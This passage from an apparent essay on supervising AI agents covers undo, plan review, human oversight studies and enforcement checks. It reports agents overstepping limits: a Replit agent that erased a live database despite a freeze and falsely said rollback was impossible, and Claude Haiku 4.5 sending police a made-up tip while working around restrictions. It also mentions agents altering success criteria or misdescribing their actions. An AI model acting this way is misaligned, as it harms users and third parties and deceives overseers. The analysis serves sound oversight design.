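Reliable undo removes dead ends. If the agent could have reached the goal from the starting state, and a command can restore that state from anywhere, then no state is a dead end as long as the agent has enough time and money left. It can go back and take a route that succeeds. For example, a reset button lets a Sokoban player recover after pushing a box into a corner. Snapshots taken shortly before risky steps are better than one taken at the start because the agent has less work to repeat.

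In the earlier model, s is the share of errors that are reversible. If undo covers a share u of the others, the new share is

s′ = s + (1 − s)u.

Suppose that only 25% of errors are initially reversible, and undo covers 80% of the rest. Then s′ is 85%, and an agent with advice succeeds in 61% of runs instead of 42%, compared with 52% for an agent with a plan but no undo. Advice with undo matches the plan alone once undo covers about 44% of the errors that were irreversible. With both a plan and advice, undo raises success from 57% to 71%. Yu and colleagues' experiment with undo switched on and off provides only weak evidence in the same direction.

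Undo doesn't make advice unnecessary, because someone still has to notice the mistake. A saga starts compensating when a step fails, but every step Anna's agent takes after the deletion appears to succeed. If the recycle bin keeps records for 30 days and Anna complains after 60, the records are already gone. Undo can also do harm by interrupting runs that were going well, as it did with Vasudev and colleagues' critic.

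### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent then erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent reported seeing what looked like an empty database and running a command to update the database's structure to match the code. The records were certainly missing, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

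A plan would probably not have prevented this unless something enforced it. The freeze was already an early instruction that covered the whole job, and a longer plan in the same prompt would have been no more binding.

A simple check could have stopped the command. During a freeze, a program can refuse every change to the live database without judging the agent's reasons. But it would have to test what a command can do, because a filter for words like "delete" could let through a command that sounds like routine maintenance. Taking away the agent's access to live data is safer still. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

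After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Even a late comment telling the agent to try the backup could have been very useful. It would have been useless if there had been no backup, or if the agent had been able to delete that too.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description of a suspect.

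The instructions were an incomplete plan. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A rule against submitting any form would have covered this case. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, the company thinks that clearer targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures.

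A clearer plan would not have prevented all of these incidents. In another case Fortune describes, the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic classes most of the incidents as "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. An agent that behaves this way needs limits that its tools enforce.

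Whether a check before execution would have worked depends on what it tested. A check based on the written instructions could have approved the tip, because they did not forbid it, just as 42 of the wrong airline calls failed none of JevAct's questions. A check that held back every form submission to a real website would have caught it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, and the model that sent the tip was supposed to be on the live web.

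Advice after the submission could not have recalled the tip, but it could have led someone to warn the police within hours. Instead, the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Resetting the test environment would not have removed the tip from police records either. The harm stayed small because the police website happened to mark the tip as spam and never forwarded it. An outbox on Anthropic's side could also have stopped the tip.

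Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The tests can now be reset, because an agent that can reach only copies of websites cannot send anything to a real police department. Agents that book flights or answer customers can't be isolated this way, because their actions have to reach other people.

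## What happens when the supervisor is a person?

Most of the supervisors so far were language models, which can read an agent's whole trajectory in seconds. People are much slower. Suppose Anna's agent takes a step every 10 seconds and writes 300 words of log for each one. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 72 seconds per step. The agent would finish all ten steps before that person had read the entry about the deletion at step 2. The same person could read a 150-word plan in 36 seconds, before the agent had changed anything.

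People also look away, or supervise several agents at once, so their comments tend to arrive later than a model's. This is another reason to expect the hypothesis about plans to hold for human supervisors. If nobody can undo the agent's actions, reading the plan may be a person's only real chance to prevent a mistake.

There is some evidence that people do better when they check early. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and fixed the agents' mistakes, checking either at selected points during the task or only at the end. Checking during the task cut the time per task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. In a smaller preliminary study, some people overlooked the original error because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself.

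But a plan is easy to approve, as well as to read, because it is short and orderly and leaves out most of the details that could go wrong. Someone who approves it may feel they have checked the agent's work, when they have checked only a description of work it hasn't done yet.

### Developers who supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The developers talked most about reviewing finished code, but they also put a lot of work into planning with the agent so they would have less to fix later. They split tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves.

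The hardest part of planning together was judging how much detail the agent needed. One developer gave the example of a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted the length of the stop to be a setting. Developers often couldn't tell in advance which of their assumptions the agent would share. A colleague merging Anna's records would know without being told that 37 orders matter more than a recent creation date, but an agent might not. Spelling out everything eventually takes more effort than the agent saves.

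The developers rarely watched an agent live, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. Developers noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Those who read along found that an agent could explain its actions confidently but wrongly. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

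Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise agents. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, they planned the next task, supervised another agent or, in one case, watched YouTube.

Park and colleagues also report that developers concentrate their effort on planning, but this finding comes from 102 Reddit threads, not the 19 people they observed. Some of the Reddit users said that a good plan let them leave agents running for days. The evidence for a general shift towards planning is weaker than it first appears, because in the first 30 threads analysed, the researchers marked 366 passages about review, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. They also chose threads with many passages about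 supervision, so the writers were probably more careful than most. Nobody measured whether those who planned more had fewer failures. The small number of passages about monitoring matches what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard in their interviews.

The Reddit users had learned to put limits in their plans as well as steps. They listed the files an agent could change, the things it must not do, and a test for when it was finished, because agents sometimes changed the criteria for success along the way or did work nobody had asked for. Even so, one of the 19 observed developers said that a plan cannot capture everything they want, and that the agent's guesses about the rest become visible only at the final review. A review at that stage comes too late to prevent a permanent deletion.

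### The Delft experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a controlled experiment on what people contribute at each stage. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the University of Queensland had 248 people supervise an assistant running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Each person did six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant wrote a plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action.

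The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan or had to accept it as written. They also varied whether the assistant carried out the plan alone or people could approve, correct or replace each action before it ran. The first plan was flawed in three of the six tasks and correct in the rest. The table shows how often the final outcome was right.

| Task | First plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
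|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, but the results on some individual tasks do. In the currency task, the plan put two exchanges into one step, so the assistant carried out only one. People could fix this by editing the plan, but few did. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and editing it made the results worse. In the trip task, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who reviewed its actions caught this more often, but still less than a quarter of the runs succeeded.

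People's trust in the plans hardly depended on the plans' quality. The study measured trust by asking participants whether they expected each plan to produce a correct outcome. According to the published figures, participants who could not edit the plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the correct ones. Letting participants edit the plans did not make their trust match the plans' quality any better. He et al. suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task asked for.

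That comparison is slightly unfair to the participants. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but it led to the right outcome in 78% of runs without any help, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust, because its plan never worked and between 80% and 89% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it. But the flaw was technical. The plan mentioned both exchanges, and readers would see the problem only if they remembered from the tutorial that each main step allows one action.

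People who took part in planning or execution also found the work more demanding and were less confident about the stage they had worked on. Their lower confidence didn't make them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

The experiment tests only half of plan-first supervision, because nobody could change the plan once execution had started, even if they noticed the missing exchange. The simulation also let people repeat a step if they disliked its result, so the experiment can't show whether reviewing plans matters more when actions are permanent.

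A smaller study gives more support for involving people while the agent works. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 people used an ordinary spreadsheet agent and one called Pista, which let them inspect and change each step. With Pista, they found errors that a review afterwards would have missed. In a spreadsheet, people can see the numbers change as the agent works, which may make errors easier to notice than in a list of proposed actions.

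### Making people read the plan

If people approve plans too easily, asking them questions about the plan might make them look more closely. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. Each task came with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o, and three of the five contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

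People judged the work less accurately when it contained an error. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty results, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions. This comparison therefore does not support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively.

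Their second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order, with the assumptions group least accurate, and also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted right answers as wrong, but that is only a guess.

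In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an agent's detailed log missed small errors with large effects. The paper then tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

The plan might include the assumption that the newest of Anna's records is the complete one, but the supervisor still has to doubt it enough to check. A form that requires the supervisor to enter the number of orders on each record before approving would probably work better than one that only displays the assumption, because the supervisor can't fill it in without looking at the records.

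### Building a plan from small choices

Someone who can't write a good plan may still recognise what they want when they see it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that helps non-experts specify a website before an agent starts building it:

1. A model divides the request, such as a site for sharing recipes, into a tree of smaller topics.
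2. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarises the answers and revises the remaining topics to fit them.
4. After the last topic, it writes a full requirements document.

To measure the benefit, Zhou and colleagues wrote requirements documents for 37 real websites. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated a non-expert user who wanted the website described in one of these documents but began with only a vague request. The score is the share of the hidden requirements that the final document met.

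| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The small choices did best with all three models. The headline gain of 54% is measured against free conversation with Gemini, which did worse than no conversation. Compared with no conversation, the gain was 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and only 4% for Claude. The 54% also depends on how the researchers averaged the scores. A simple average of the published scores for the document's five parts rises by 31%.

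The better documents also led to better websites. When an agent built sites from them, a model acting as judge gave the sites an average score of 0.656, compared with 0.338 for sites built from documents written without any conversation.

The evidence about real people is limited to one non-expert who used the system on 10 cases. The documents improved as this person answered more questions. The simulated users had a complete description of what they wanted, whereas real users often work that out along the way. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system can build on an early misunderstanding, since each answer shapes later questions.

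Still, this approach deals with a problem that approval alone does not, because the user makes decisions before there is a polished plan to agree with. Anna's company could ask an employee which record should survive when two conflict: the newest, the one with the most orders, or neither until someone has checked them. The employee could easily answer that question, even if they would never have thought to write the rule into a plan.

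### Editing the plan or commenting on it

Once there is a plan, the supervisor needs a way to change it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the Delft experiment's, compares several ways of doing this. The paper's system, AMBIPOM, coordinates four agents that specialise in code, mathematics, search and common sense. AMBIPOM draws the plan as a graph, with a box for each subtask and arrows showing which results feed into which later steps. The user can edit the graph directly or comment in words on the whole plan or a selected part.

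Thirteen employees of a research lab used the system to repair faulty plans for questions such as how far apart two athletes were born.

| Way to change the plan | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Edit boxes and arrows by hand | Exact control | Most effort |
| Merge or split steps with a model's help | Less effort than editing by hand | The model may choose badly |
| Comment on the whole plan | Least effort | May change parts that were fine |
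| Comment on a selected part | Fewer rounds of conversation | Hard to select the right part |

The participants mixed these methods, typically commenting first to make broad changes and then fixing details by hand. Ten of the 13 usually inspected the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. Running a plan early is fine when the task is looking up birthplaces, but it is dangerous when the plan deletes records. The plans were slightly better when people could only edit by hand and comment on the whole plan than when they had the extra options.

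He and colleagues also tested how well a model carries out such comments, using 1,150 plans that they had deliberately damaged. On arithmetic problems, the plan led to the right answer in 84% of cases after a comment on the whole plan and in 55% after a comment on one part. Comments on one part did much worse than comments on the whole plan when they asked for a missing step (13% against 86%), but slightly better when they only changed the description of a step (90% against 86%). A model that revises one part is given only that part, so it can reword a step but may lack the information needed to connect an added step to the rest. Giving it the full plan raised the average from 55% to 66%.

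Users worried that a comment on the whole plan might spoil other parts of it, and one compared it to rolling dice. This happened less than they feared in the benchmark, where at least 97% of the steps that should have stayed the same did. So if Anna's plan deletes the old record without first moving its orders, a comment on the whole plan is probably the better choice, because the repair needs a new step.

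Participants came to trust the model's help more over the session. Early on they examined intermediate results, but later they accepted answers that merely looked plausible. He and colleagues attribute this partly to fatigue, as sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. The participants worked in AI research and described themselves as careful checkers, so there is little reason to expect an office worker who approves plans all day to be more persistent.

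### When the agent leaves the approved plan

Someone who reads a plan carefully can notice a missing backup, steps in the wrong order, or a rule they know to be wrong, such as keeping the newest record. How much this helps depends on how often plans are wrong and how often the reader notices. In the earlier illustrative 20-step example, 5% of plans were wrong and the agent succeeded 52% of the time. A reader who replaced every wrong plan with a right one would raise the success rate only to 54%, because most failures happen during execution. If half of all plans were wrong, that reader would raise it from 27% to 54%. A reader who caught only 15% of the wrong plans, roughly the share of people who distrusted the currency plan when they couldn't edit it, would raise it from 27% to 31%.

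Approving a plan cannot catch mistakes in details the plan leaves open. In the Delft experiment, He and colleagues counted 717 runs with a high-quality plan, and 235 of them still ended wrong. In 49% of these failures, the assistant chose the right action but gave it a wrong value. In another 49%, it failed to produce a usable action, and in 3% it chose the wrong action. Many of the failures came from the trip task, which accounted for more than four fifths of them among people who couldn't edit the plan. Newer models would also produce far fewer unusable actions, but those normally change nothing, while a wrong value can do permanent damage. If a person approves a plan to "delete the duplicate" and the agent then enters the wrong record number, that person could not have seen the mistake in the plan.

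Agents also depart from clear plans, as the earlier studies of programming agents found. Yet many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and reviewed it because that was easier than reading the code. When the agent has departed from the plan, developers who review this way approve work it never did. The agent's own log may not reveal the difference either. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?*, the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. A supervisor therefore has to look at the changed files or records.

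Before a deletion, the automatic checks of a plan's conditions discussed earlier can do part of this comparison and prompt the person if something doesn't match. One Reddit user in Park and colleagues' study preferred such programs to written instructions, which an agent can lose track of as its context fills up, whereas a program runs its check every time.

The person then judges one action instead of a long log, but may still approve it without thinking, especially late in the day. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. An approved plan can reduce these questions further. If the plan names the record and the conditions for deleting it, the program needs to ask only when the agent's action doesn't match the plan.
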